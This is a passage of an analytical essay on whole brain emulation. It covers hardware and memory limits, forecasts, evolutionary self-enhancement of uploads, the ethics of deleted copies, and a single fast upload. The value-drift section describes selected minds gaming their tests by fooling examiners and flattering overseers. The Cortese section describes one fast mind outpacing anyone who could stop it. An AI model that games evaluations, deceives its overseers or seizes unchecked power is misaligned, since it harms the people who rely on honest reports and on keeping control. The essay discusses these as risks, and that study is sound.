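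Other estimates are lower. The online essay *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* compares 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate of the brain's computing power, to one high-end graphics processor (GPU) from 2023. But that figure assumes that nearly all the relevant computation happens at synapses and that a model could carry it out efficiently. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model with five electrical compartments per neuron would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which originally had 100,000 GPUs and a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. Their model includes short-term changes in synapses but no lasting ones, so it couldn't form new memories.

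All these figures depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", the assumption that at some level the finer details stop mattering to the behaviour above them. A programmer, for example, can ignore the exact voltages in a chip as long as the ones and zeros come out right. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies can change the whole flow, and emulation would be infeasible if brains worked the same way. If brains do have scale separation, researchers will probably have to find the right level of detail by trial and error on small animals.

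### What the largest simulations leave out

Two teams have run models with about as many neurons as the human brain or the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues published a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. They drew its connections at random from probability distributions based on anatomical studies. The model reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and some of its neurons fired at rates within the range seen in animals.

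Lu and colleagues later simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They used brain scans to estimate the density of neurons and the connections between regions, in blocks 3 mm on a side, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person looking at pictures in a scanner. The simulated and recorded activity correlated at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions where they fed in the input. After further training, the model predicted how people would rate the emotional content of images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66.

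Neither model has any real person's synapses. A block 3 mm on a side contains a huge number of neurons, and the scan doesn't show which of them connect. Lu's model also has about half as many synapses as the lowest estimate for a human brain and a twentieth as many as the highest. It could match a person's average brain activity without containing any of their memories.

Rodent models are smaller and more detailed. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with realistic shapes and ion channels, and connected them according to which branches came close to each other. The Allen Institute modelled part of the mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, and independent experiments confirmed some of this model's predictions about the wiring. But both models combine data from many animals. Several sets of parameters could also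 produce similar activity, so matching the brain's activity doesn't prove that a model has the right mechanism.

The "digital twins" in the news in 2026 are coarser still. 张's *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (2026) reports that an international team built one for each of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each twin has 90 regions, so one region stands for nearly a billion neurons on average, and the team tuned each twin to reproduce a scan of that person's brain at rest. The twins of healthy people differed from those of people with dementia, which could be medically useful. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a model on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

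A medical twin also has a different purpose from an upload. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) describes a twin as a model that changes along with a living person, and lists keeping it up to date as one of three main barriers. An upload needs only one snapshot, but that snapshot has to be good enough for the upload to run without further updates from the person.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

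When a simulated neuron fires, the computer must find each of its thousands of synapses in memory, do a little arithmetic on each and store the result. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data. If the target neuron is on another chip, the signal must also cross a network.

Chips have been improving in the wrong proportions for this kind of work, a problem engineers call the memory wall. About every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan does about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

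Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern GPU can supply. But the model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they considered has 0.288 terabytes.

If each synapse in a human brain needs three four-byte numbers to record its current strength and recent use, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses would take 1.2 to 12 petabytes, before storing which neurons each synapse connects. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of memory. Lu's GPUs had about 224 terabytes in total, or fewer than five bytes per synapse, which is enough for little more than one number each.

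In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses on only 27 processors. To avoid storing the random connections, he recalculated them whenever he needed them. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. This method can't work for an upload, however fast the processors, because randomly generated connections don't encode a person's memories.

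Most brain simulators update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which can reduce the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest systems with chips built for event-driven work, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take at least 780.

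### Slower or faster than a person

At the speed of Lu's simulation, an upload would take between 65 and 119 years of outside time to live one subjective year. Biological researchers would outpace it, and any time it spent enhancing itself would put it further behind. Reaching normal speed just by adding more of the same GPUs would take at least 900,000, even if the work divided perfectly. Running at 1,000 times normal speed would take about 900 million. Newer chips are much faster, but a faithful emulation would also have to do much more computation per neuron.

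Sandberg and Bostrom were more hopeful and expected even early emulations to run close to real time. Most of the brain simulations they surveyed ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time, but they attributed this mainly to research habits. Scientists tend to build the largest model their computer can hold and then wait for the result, while somebody who cared about speed would choose differently. Their explanation seems right for past simulations, but it is less reassuring about a first upload, because its builders can't choose a smaller brain.

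The speed of light limits how fast an emulation can run, however much is spent on hardware. A signal takes roughly a millisecond or more to travel between distant parts of a brain, and an emulation has to deliver it in that time divided by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, a millisecond becomes a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. That is enough to cross a large data centre, but network switches would use up much of the time. At a speed-up of one million, light can travel only 30 centimetres, so most of the model would have to fit inside a box not much bigger than a head. The box would also have to shed the heat from a million times as many operations per second as the model performs at normal speed.

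So a moderate speed-up looks like an engineering problem, but a million-fold one would need hardware very different from a cluster of GPUs. Running several copies is easier than speeding one up, because the copies don't have to exchange signals with each other a thousand times per subjective second.

### Checking that it is the right person

The roadmap distinguishes an emulation that behaves like a human being from one that behaves like a particular human being. The first must show the full range of normal human behaviour and learning. The second must keep most of the person's memories and skills, and its activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other. A further standard is a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original can't tell which of the two is answering them.

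*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imagined future in which a company can build a working mind by 2080 but is still far from being able to upload a particular person. The company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts with settings averaged across all of them and becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. She might do useful research, but there would be no original to compare her with and no reason to expect her to share any volunteer's values.

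Tests already exist for small animals. In ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and predicts the next 30, and the error is measured for each of more than 70,000 neurons. A comparable test for a person would need recordings that nobody can make. Behaviour is easier to observe but, as with the walking fly, it is weak evidence about the mechanisms that produce it.

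A better behavioural test could start before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal first and checking whether its emulation still responds as trained. A person could record private memories and practise an unusual skill, and examiners could later test the upload on both. This would catch an emulation that behaved plausibly but lacked the person's memories or skills. It might miss a slight change in patience or ambition, though, which could affect whether the upload chose to enhance itself.

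### If scanning comes long after cheap computing

Writers on AI call it a "hardware overhang" when computing becomes plentiful before anyone has the software to use it. With uploads, the missing software is an accurate scan and the knowledge to turn it into a model. If these arrived late, the first successful upload could run on hardware that was already cheap, and its owners could make many copies at once. If computing were the last obstacle instead, the first upload would probably be slow, expensive and the only one, and people would have longer to adjust.

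Rough extrapolation suggests an overhang, with computers fast enough to run an emulation before a human brain can be mapped for $10 billion. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years since the worm connectome of 1986. It would have to fall from $100 to about 12 cents to meet that budget, which would take until the late 2070s at the same pace. If computing speed continued to triple every two years, a machine of El Capitan's class would reach the roadmap's figure for level 5 in about 16 years and for level 6 in about 28. Computing would take about as long as scanning to be ready only if emulation needed 10³⁰ operations per second, the top of the roadmap's range.

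Neither trend is dependable, since automated proofreading could bring the scan forward by decades and chips may not keep improving at the same rate for that long. The memory wall would also weaken the effect, because over 30 years the same trends would multiply arithmetic speed by 14 million but the bandwidth between chips by only about 150. An overhang would therefore be more likely to produce many uploads running at moderate speeds than one running a million times faster than a person.

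### Forecasts

In the most systematic forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg simulated many futures with different assumptions about scanning, neuroscience and computing. For each one, he randomly drew the level of detail needed, centred on electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it was feasible at all.

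His results also complicate the case for an overhang. In the futures where emulation came early, a simple model of the brain was usually enough. In those where it came late, the model tended to need more detail, and computing was more often the obstacle. So a long wait for uploads doesn't guarantee plenty of spare hardware when they arrive, because needing a very detailed model could be what caused the wait.

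In recent work, specialists have mostly avoided naming a year for human brain emulation. Bradley and Saad write that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever". Zanichelli and colleagues think that computers able to run a human brain in real time may come in the "not-too-distant future", but that scanning one would take facilities on the scale of modern chip factories. They expect an emulated mouse to be the milestone that attracts investment of that size, and estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a modest increase in funding might make a large difference.

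Advances in AI are the main reason to expect faster progress than these trends imply. AI already reduces the labour of proofreading, and Bradley and Saad suggest that AI systems doing research could speed up the rest of the work too. But AI that could do so much of the neuroscience would arrive before uploads, and might by then be doing the research that people hoped uploads would do.

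## Searching for a smarter brain by trial and selection

The builders of the first upload might know how each of its parts behaves without understanding how those parts together produce thought. Alex Mennen, who writes about risks from AI, has proposed that uploads could still enhance themselves by running an evolutionary algorithm on their own brain models. The algorithm would make many variants of a model, test them, keep the best and repeat the process. Evolution produced the human brain without anyone understanding how it worked, and Mennen thinks uploads could probably set off an intelligence explosion in a similar way.

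### One generation

Each generation begins with copying, which is easy. If the computers have room for a thousand uploads, the operator makes a thousand identical copies of the current best one.

The operator then changes each copy in a different way. Altering a few synapses at random would probably achieve nothing, since a human brain has so many. The operator would do better to vary settings that affect many cells at once, such as the number of receptors on one type of neuron or the rate at which synapses strengthen. Sotala (2012) suggests in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering.

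Each copy needs time to adjust to its change before the operator tests it, and testing is the slow step. A memory test takes minutes, but the operator wants a mind that is better at hard problems, such as designing the next round of changes. The obvious way to find one is to give the copies hard problems and wait. Testing research ability this way could take subjective months or years. Mennen expects the search to be very slow in subjective time unless somebody finds a much quicker way to measure a brain's abilities.

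Finally, the operator compares the scores with those of unaltered copies that took the same tests, and copies the winner for the next round.

Some simple statistics show why a quick test is a poor substitute for a slow one. Suppose the changes in ability follow a bell curve with mean −m and standard deviation s. The mean is negative because most changes to a working brain make it worse. If the test scores have a correlation of r with the real changes in ability, the best scorer among N copies will have an expected change of

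−m + r × s × z(N),

where z(N) is the expected highest value in N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 3.2 for a thousand copies and 4.9 for a million.

Now let m equal s. With a thousand copies and an hour-long test whose correlation is 0.3, the winner is on average no better than the original. With the same number of copies and a year-long test whose correlation is 0.9, the winner is better by about 1.9s. With a million copies and the hour-long test, it is better by only about 0.5s. In this example, using the better test helps much more than making a thousand times as many copies. The figures are invented, and real changes to a brain may produce fewer large improvements than a bell curve implies.

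A search of fifty generations, with a subjective year of testing for each, would take about 18 days of outside time at a speed-up of 1,000, assuming enough hardware to run all thousand copies at that speed. Mennen points out that running ten emulations at a tenth of the speed should cost about the same as running one at full speed. By the same reasoning, hardware that can run one upload at 1,000 times normal speed can run a thousand at normal speed. An operator with only that much hardware would need a year for each generation and fifty years for the whole search.

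Nobody knows whether fifty generations would be enough. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts the evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans at about five million years, which is 200,000 generations of 25 years each. An operator could select much more strictly than nature did, and for intelligence alone, so the search might need far fewer generations. But the comparison gives no reason to expect a result within a few dozen. Whether a search that long is worth starting depends on how much research the upload has ahead of it.

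### What else an upload could change

Sotala's survey covers several ways a digital mind could change itself. They differ mainly in how much someone would have to understand first.

| Route | What changes | What somebody would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or connections | The size of the brain model | Where to add them, how to connect them, and whether the rest of the brain can use them |
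| Better algorithms | How an existing part of the brain does its job | What that part computes, and a better way to compute it |
| New modules | A specialised system for a new kind of information | Which patterns in that information matter, and how the brain could use the module's output |
| Changed motivation | Boredom, fatigue or interest in a task | Which circuits produce the feeling, and what else they do |
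| Linked minds | Direct connections between uploads | How activity in one brain could carry meaning for another |

Adding neurons seems to require the least knowledge. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats and humans and across species, and suggests that extra capacity could act like a larger working memory. Hanson once called enlargement a good bet, and suggested adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion, then searching for better relative sizes of the regions. That search would be a version of Mennen's with fewer things to vary.

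Better algorithms could bring larger gains, but they are harder to find. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. The programmers who improved those algorithms could read the code they were changing, but an upload would have to work with neurons and synapses. Sotala accepts that self-improvement may be harder for uploads than for AI that people designed to be easy to modify.

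New modules would need the most design work. One of Sotala's examples is Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light, somebody with a codic cortex would see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. Random changes to an existing brain are unlikely to produce such a module, because a half-built one would be useless and the search would discard it.

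An operator could also change an upload's motivation without redesigning it, by saving a copy while the upload was rested and keen to work, then going back to that copy whenever the running one got tired. This needs almost no neuroscience, but the restored copy would remember nothing that happened after it was saved. Editing out tiredness would avoid this memory loss but would require knowing how the brain produces tiredness.

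### Whether emulation can be pushed past the human level

Chalmers doubts that emulation is "extendible", since doing it better just gives a more accurate copy. He says ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible either, because doing it better doesn't mean the children will be geniuses. He concludes that some other method would have to supplement emulation to get beyond human-level intelligence.

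Chalmers does count artificial evolution among the extendible methods. If it produced human-level AI, he thinks people could soon get something better by improving the process or running it for longer. Mennen's proposal would apply artificial evolution to an emulation, so it could be the supplement that Chalmers says is necessary. Chalmers's argument doesn't fully apply to Mennen's proposal, though, because he was describing AI that had evolved in a computer from the beginning. The process that produced it would already have a record of improving that kind of system. An upload's operator would be starting a new process, with no such record, on a finished brain.

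Chalmers also considers the objection that human brains could be at a "local maximum", where no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. He finds this fairly implausible but doesn't rule it out. A local maximum would be a bigger problem for Mennen's search than for most other methods, because a search that keeps only improvements stops when every small change makes the brain worse. An engineer who understood the brain could make ten changes at once that were each harmful alone but useful together, whereas a blind search would be very unlikely to find that combination.

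Even if emulation leads to an extendible method, it might not do so quickly. In Chalmers's argument, the step from human-level AI to something better happens "soon after", which he defines as within decades. He calls this conservative, but it is much longer than the few weeks of outside time in the optimistic version of the search.

### How easy brains are to improve

Some of the limits that shaped the human brain would not apply to an upload. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) note in *The Wisdom of Nature* that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a larger brain had to help them get enough extra food to fuel it. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. An upload needs no food and has no skull to fit through a birth canal, so engineers could add neurons that these limits kept evolution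 from adding.

The evidence that extra neurons would help is weaker than this suggests. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, and an updated version of their argument, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), gives about 0.4. Even at 0.4, brain size statistically accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability, and Yudkowsky warns that something else, such as childhood nutrition, could affect both brain size and ability.

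Yudkowsky also doubts that childbirth has kept human brains from growing larger. Some people have unusually large heads, and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. If bigger brains had brought large advantages in recent evolution, human heads would probably be as large as childbirth allows, and they don't seem to be. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Having no skull would therefore free an upload from a real limit, though perhaps not the most important one.

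Yudkowsky is optimistic mainly for two reasons unrelated to size. First, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and programmers write code with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting other people. He infers that there is a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Second, he argues that evolution improved the brains of human ancestors by small, blind steps, with no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. That record is probably the best evidence for Mennen's proposal, because blind search has already worked on brains similar to ours.

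Bostrom and Sandberg's "evolutionary optimality challenge" supports the opposite conclusion. The challenge is to explain why people haven't already evolved a proposed enhancement. If there is no good explanation, the enhancement may well have a hidden drawback. For example, stimulants can reduce the need for sleep, but sleep seems to do more than save energy. Until researchers know what else it does, they can't tell what a person would lose by sleeping less.

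There are three kinds of good answer: circumstances may have changed, as they have with food and childbirth; people may want something that evolution did not select for; or they may have tools that evolution lacked. Mathematical ability is a promising case because ancestral humans had little use for formal mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve it, perhaps while weakening the sense of smell or the ability to navigate, which many uploads would accept.

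The argument that people have better tools than evolution supports Mennen's search less than it supports other methods. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of working backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it, which a blind search can't do. Mennen's search uses evolution's method, so it could get stuck in the same places. But the operator can alter things that no gene controls separately, test each variant far more thoroughly than nature would, and copy whatever the parent has learned along with its brain.

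The challenge is also only a rule of thumb for biomedical treatments that are possible now or soon will be. Bostrom and colleagues say in a footnote that at more advanced stages of technology, it will be more reasonable to assume that people can improve on evolution. A civilisation with uploads would have better scanning and computing, but not necessarily a better understanding of the brain.

Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that brains are hard to modify because every part evolved to work with the other parts as they are. One of his examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the rear part of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal part is spared. People who have it are often talkative and extremely sociable. As children they lack the usual fear of strangers, and they have trouble with simple problems about shapes. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky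 suggests that signals from the frontal cortex dominate because the rest is smaller. If that is right, changing the relative sizes of brain regions, as Hanson's search would, can alter someone's personality as well as their abilities.

Yudkowsky expects the danger to grow with each change. The first might work, but every later one would act on a brain further from the one that evolution tested. He still says that trial and error could succeed. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he has more recently suggested enhancing human intelligence as a main way to avoid extinction by AI, provided that people can delay advanced AI for long enough. These views are consistent if enhancement is dangerous but could bring large gains.

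Mennen thinks brains are tougher than this. Some people function well after surgeons have removed half of their brain, and electrical stimulation can improve performance on narrow tasks. The surgery shows that a brain can survive a large change, but not that it would benefit from one. A brain that compensates well for damage may also cancel out attempted improvements. The evidence from stimulation is more relevant, though improving a narrow task could worsen something that nobody measured.

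In *The Age of Em*, according to Mennen, Hanson expects little from evolutionary search because random changes usually do harm and nobody knows enough to choose better ones. When the two discussed it, Hanson was less sure that uploads would gain little intelligence this way, but he still didn't expect the gains to transform their society. Hanson also doubts sudden takeoffs. In a passage from the book quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he says that believers in a local intelligence explosion assume that one team could find a powerful set of undiscovered design improvements and keep it secret for long enough. Mennen needs a much weaker assumption, because many small improvements could add up to a large one even if they were found slowly and shared widely.

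The brain's age is another difficulty. In a 2023 comment on *We have to Upgrade*, an essay about enhancing people, Carl Shulman argued that it would be hard to improve adult brains greatly with implants, because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. An upload of an adult would have the same problem. The operator could alter the genes in the model, but many of them would already have had their effect. To benefit from changing those genes, the operator would have to simulate a brain growing from infancy, which requires a theory of development that a scan of an adult doesn't provide.

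AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that much of the variation in human intelligence could come from harmful mutations, in which case a genius may simply be someone with fewer of them. So even though geniuses and ordinary people have very similar brains, the step from one to the other need not be small. A search might quickly bring an average upload up to the level of the best human scientists by repairing such faults, then slow down sharply once none were left, because going further would mean inventing improvements.

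### How selection changes what a mind wants

Suppose the original upload is a chemist who enjoys hard problems, loves her family and would never fake a result. The operator scores each copy by how many problems it solves in a subjective year. One copy cares less about her family, so it has more time for work. Another cares only about its score and finds a way to fool the examiners. Both could outscore a copy that thinks slightly better but keeps all the chemist's values. The operator keeps the highest scorer, and its values become the starting point for the next generation.

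This is value drift, and nobody in the example intended it. Selecting for high test scores favors whatever raises them, and motives affect scores just as intelligence does. Values can also drift when the drift itself doesn't raise the score. A change that improves one ability may also affect temperament, as Williams syndrome suggests. Other changes may alter values without affecting the score, so the operator has no reason to notice them.

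How far values drift depends on whether the changes cancel out. If each generation shifts them a distance d in a random direction, they will typically be d√n from where they started after n generations, or 10d after a hundred. If the test shifts them in the same direction every time, the distance is nd, or 100d after a hundred. A test that consistently favours overwork or ruthlessness would therefore do much more damage than one whose results didn't depend on motives.

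Testing for sanity and character would catch only problems that show up in time. Yudkowsky warns that some kinds of madness might take a while to become visible, and that a mind might not notice its goals shifting gradually. If 1% of winning copies had a serious fault that the tests missed, a search of a hundred generations would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty winner.

An upload that edits its own motives runs a more direct risk, "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala gives the example of an upload that deals with grief by making itself believe that its dead friends are alive. Afterwards it might not want to correct the belief.

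Mennen accepts that a careless search would probably produce a superintelligence with the wrong values, and proposes two remedies. The first is to leave a long time between generations, so that each improved upload could study the search and find ways to reduce further drift in values before the next round. Mennen hopes that the uploads would become clever enough to improve themselves with little further drift before their values had changed too much.

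The second remedy is to stop early. Once the uploads were somewhat smarter than any human, they would abandon the search and work on designing safe AI from scratch, if that looked easier than continuing. This limits n, so it should reduce drift even if no one understands its cause.

Both remedies make the search slower or weaker, and a rival who ignored them could get ahead. Mennen therefore prefers that brain emulation be a monopoly or heavily regulated. Slow testing would make supervision easier, since unmodified uploads running at the same speed would have subjective months or years to watch each generation.

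Vladimir Nesov, who has written about how to give AI human values, thinks this kind of plan can't work without a theory of what human values are, because we "can't hold constant a concept (preference/values) that we don't understand". Without such a theory, he thinks either the uploads will hardly improve, or their values will drift until they are intelligent enough to stop the drift, and by then the values they protect will no longer be human.

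His argument depends on drift not correcting itself. If the chemist's successor cares less about honesty than she did, it has no reason to want her honesty back, and it may well design the next test to suit its own values. Long generations would then give it more time to preserve the wrong values. Mennen's first remedy works only if the early uploads remain loyal to the original's values, which the search puts at risk.

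Another participant in the same discussion objected that people's values change throughout their lives, and most people don't regard this as a disaster. An enhanced mind might even understand better what it had wanted all along. Nesov answered that a person's deepest preferences can include growing and changing in some ways but not in others, and that uncontrolled drift would occur regardless of those preferences. This is a good reply to the claim that any change is acceptable, but it doesn't show that slight drift would be fatal, and Nesov didn't estimate how fast values would drift.

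Some safeguards are possible without a complete theory. The operator could keep the original chemist running and ask her to judge each new version, much as people judge a friend's character without a theory of it. That should catch large changes early on, but it would work less well once the enhanced version was intelligent enough to tell her what she wanted to hear. Sotala mentions a stricter safeguard, in which a mind formally proves that a change will not alter its goals. But a proof requires an exact statement of the goals, which for a human brain is the theory that Nesov says is missing.

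The damage also depends on the kind of drift. Mennen thinks that an upload with partly corrupted values would probably produce a future much worse than the best possible one but better than extinction, since it would start with human values. Slightly changing the balance between two existing goals might do little harm, while losing a goal entirely could do a great deal. One critic replied that the most likely result was a mind that still wanted power over others but had lost its compassion. Mennen had already acknowledged a similar risk, noting that because human brains are capable of malice, this route is slightly more likely than AI designed from scratch to end in something worse than extinction.

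### The copies that fail

A search with a thousand copies in each of fifty generations would create 50,000 minds and keep fifty of them. Since the average change to a brain is harmful, Mennen expects many of the rest to be psychologically broken. Chalmers thinks uploads would probably be conscious. If so, some of these copies could spend a subjective year confused, terrified or in pain.

In the procedure Sotala describes, the operator could make room for new copies by deleting those whose changes proved neutral as well as those whose changes did harm, so many of the deleted copies would have nothing wrong with them. Yudkowsky uses the word "murdered" for a changed mind that is replaced with an earlier backup. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that if the replacement comes soon after a bad change, the person has only lost a day they won't remember.

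That reply is reasonable for a test that lasts an hour, but much less so for one that lasts a year. By then the copy has memories, and perhaps friendships with other copies, that no backup contains. The chemist could agree to the search beforehand, and every copy would remember agreeing. But the search alters the copies' minds, so a copy might no longer accept the agreement when it was due to be deleted.

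The ethical problem therefore gets worse as the tests get better, because choosing better winners takes longer tests. Mennen's long generations might reduce value drift, but they would also give failed copies longer lives to lose or suffer through.

Pausing the failures instead of deleting them would avoid some of this. A human brain's synapses seem to require at least 1.2 petabytes, so storing all 50,000 copies would take at least 60 exabytes, several times what a large data centre holds today. The operator could also stop a test as soon as a copy showed distress, or try changes on emulated mice first, though a mouse can't show whether a change would improve scientific reasoning. A reader of Mennen's proposal suggested using embryo selection to raise the intelligence of people who would later be uploaded. Mennen agreed that methods like this would usually be much less risky, but expected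 smaller gains.

An upload that found the search unacceptable could refuse to take part, but that would leave the search to uploads with fewer objections. Mennen thinks the first people to undergo a risky, destructive scan may be unusually tolerant of risk, and that the uploads willing to run the search would be those not horrified by creating broken copies of themselves. Both effects would tend to exclude the people most likely to be careful about value drift.

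## One upload running much faster than people

Mennen's search needs enough computers to run a thousand copies. Franco Cortese, who writes about uploading, describes a scenario with only one upload, whose advantage is speed. In his essay *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, which the Lifeboat Foundation published in about 2013, a wealthy person pays for a scan of their brain, and the upload then runs on a supercomputer at a million times human speed. The essay uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI whose design doesn't come from a brain.

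Cortese argued that the price of computing power hardly matters for forecasting an intelligence explosion if one upload can set it off, because that upload needs only one machine, however expensive. Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, looked for the year in which $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Cortese expected a rich individual to go first, because a government or company would worry about its liability for a mind that nobody understands, and a company couldn't patent something whose workings it couldn't describe.

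### What the upload would do with its time

Cortese suggests three ways to use the speed-up. The upload could modify its own mind. It could design better computers, or direct money to people designing them. Or it could build an AI that improves itself.

The essay's main argument is that the upload could build AI before biological researchers do. If it arrived even a week before they finished, it would experience many lifetimes in which to finish first. Cortese thinks speed alone would give the upload a massive advantage, and that modifying itself would increase this advantage. But the scenario doesn't require the upload to enhance itself first, because designing an AI counts as ordinary research.

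Several of Cortese's figures for the time available are wrong, and they don't agree with each other.

| Outside time | Cortese's figure | Actual subjective time at a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 250 years | 114 years |
| 1 day | 6,000 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 1,750 years | 19,000 years |
| 1 month | 75,000 years | 83,000 years |

Cortese's essay gives an upload less subjective time in a week than in a day, probably because Cortese multiplied the hourly figure by seven instead of the daily one. Correcting the error strengthens the argument, because a week's head start would give the upload about eleven times as many subjective years as Cortese thought.

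The million-fold speed-up is harder to defend. Cortese bases it on signals travelling about a million times faster in electronic circuits than between neurons. One reader objected that signal speed isn't processing speed, and Cortese's own numbers support the objection. Cortese uses Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and points out that supercomputers could already match it. But a machine that only matches a brain would run an upload at normal speed. Running it a million times faster would take 2 × 10²² calculations per second, about 12,000 times what El Capitan can do, even before allowing for limits from heat and the speed of light.

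Building an AI also requires training models and running experiments, and the computers used for this don't speed up just because the researcher does. If a training run took a day, the upload would wait 2,700 subjective years for the result. With a week's head start, it would have 19,000 subjective years to think but could run only a week's worth of experiments.

How much the extra thinking would help is uncertain. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining an AI laboratory with the usual amount of computing power but much less time and fewer researchers. They argue that anyone who expects that laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with many very fast researchers to make much more. They add that if the laboratory with less time would do nearly as well as a normal one, extra speed wouldn't help much either.

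Cortese doubted that the scenario would be good news. It would give one person the power to decide what happened to everyone else, and people outside would probably be too slow to stop them. Cortese preferred an intelligence explosion in which everybody improved at the same rate.

### Copying without understanding

Cortese calls copying a brain without understanding how it works "blind replication". Someone could copy an unfamiliar machine in the same way, part by part. The copy might work perfectly, but its builder couldn't predict the effects of changing a part, because they wouldn't know what else depended on it. Cortese concludes that blind replication rules out any significant modification, which seems to leave the upload unable to enhance itself.

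Cortese answers that the upload could copy itself, change the copy and see what happens. This is much like Mennen's search, but Cortese hopes that the upload would also learn from each result how its brain works, until it could predict the effects of a change before making it. Cortese also expects that improving abilities the upload already has, perhaps by adding synapses to existing neurons or letting them use more kinds of transmitter, would be easier than creating an entirely new ability.

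A million-fold speed-up would make the slowness of testing modified minds much less of a problem. A subjective year would pass in 32 seconds, so an upload that could run only one copy at a time could test a thousand variants for a year each in about nine hours. Fifty generations would take about 18 days. At a speed-up of 1,000, the same search would take 50 years. Cortese's answer to blind replication therefore depends heavily on the million-fold speed-up, which is the least plausible number in the essay.

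The same reader argued that copying a brain without understanding how it works would also limit the speed-up, because a model built with less understanding needs more detail and so runs more slowly. The reader added that circuit designers find it hard to speed up a device they don't understand.

The reader also asked why a fast upload would want to do anything. A faithful upload would presumably want whatever the original person wanted, so this objection applies more to a poor copy. But someone who paid a fortune to be uploaded may have done it to avoid dying, and might have little interest in spending thousands of years on AI research.

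### The time chamber

Another reader of Cortese's essay thought a lone fast mind would be at a disadvantage, because civilisation depends on millions of people sharing ideas. The essayist Gwern Branwen examines a similar worry in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, using a chamber from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. The chamber's door opens once a day, and the people inside live through a full year between openings, so they live 365 times faster than people outside.

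Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. Nobody inside can send or receive a message until the door opens, and they have only what they brought with them. A researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs one email answered, may have to wait most of a year. People in the chamber also age normally. A student could come out after a few weeks of outside time with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent the best years of their life in something like a prison.

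The chamber is most useful when a head start is worth a lot of money and the work needs nothing from outside. A hedge fund might send in its analysts to get a year ahead of its rivals. Mathematicians could work there, but they are rarely in enough of a hurry to justify the cost. Medical researchers couldn't run a trial inside because their patients would be outside. Programmers could write a year's worth of features overnight, but their company would still have to test and release them at normal speed. Gwern expects a world with such chambers to look much like ours, with occasional bursts of progress.

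Gwern gives four reasons why an upload would be better placed than someone in the chamber:

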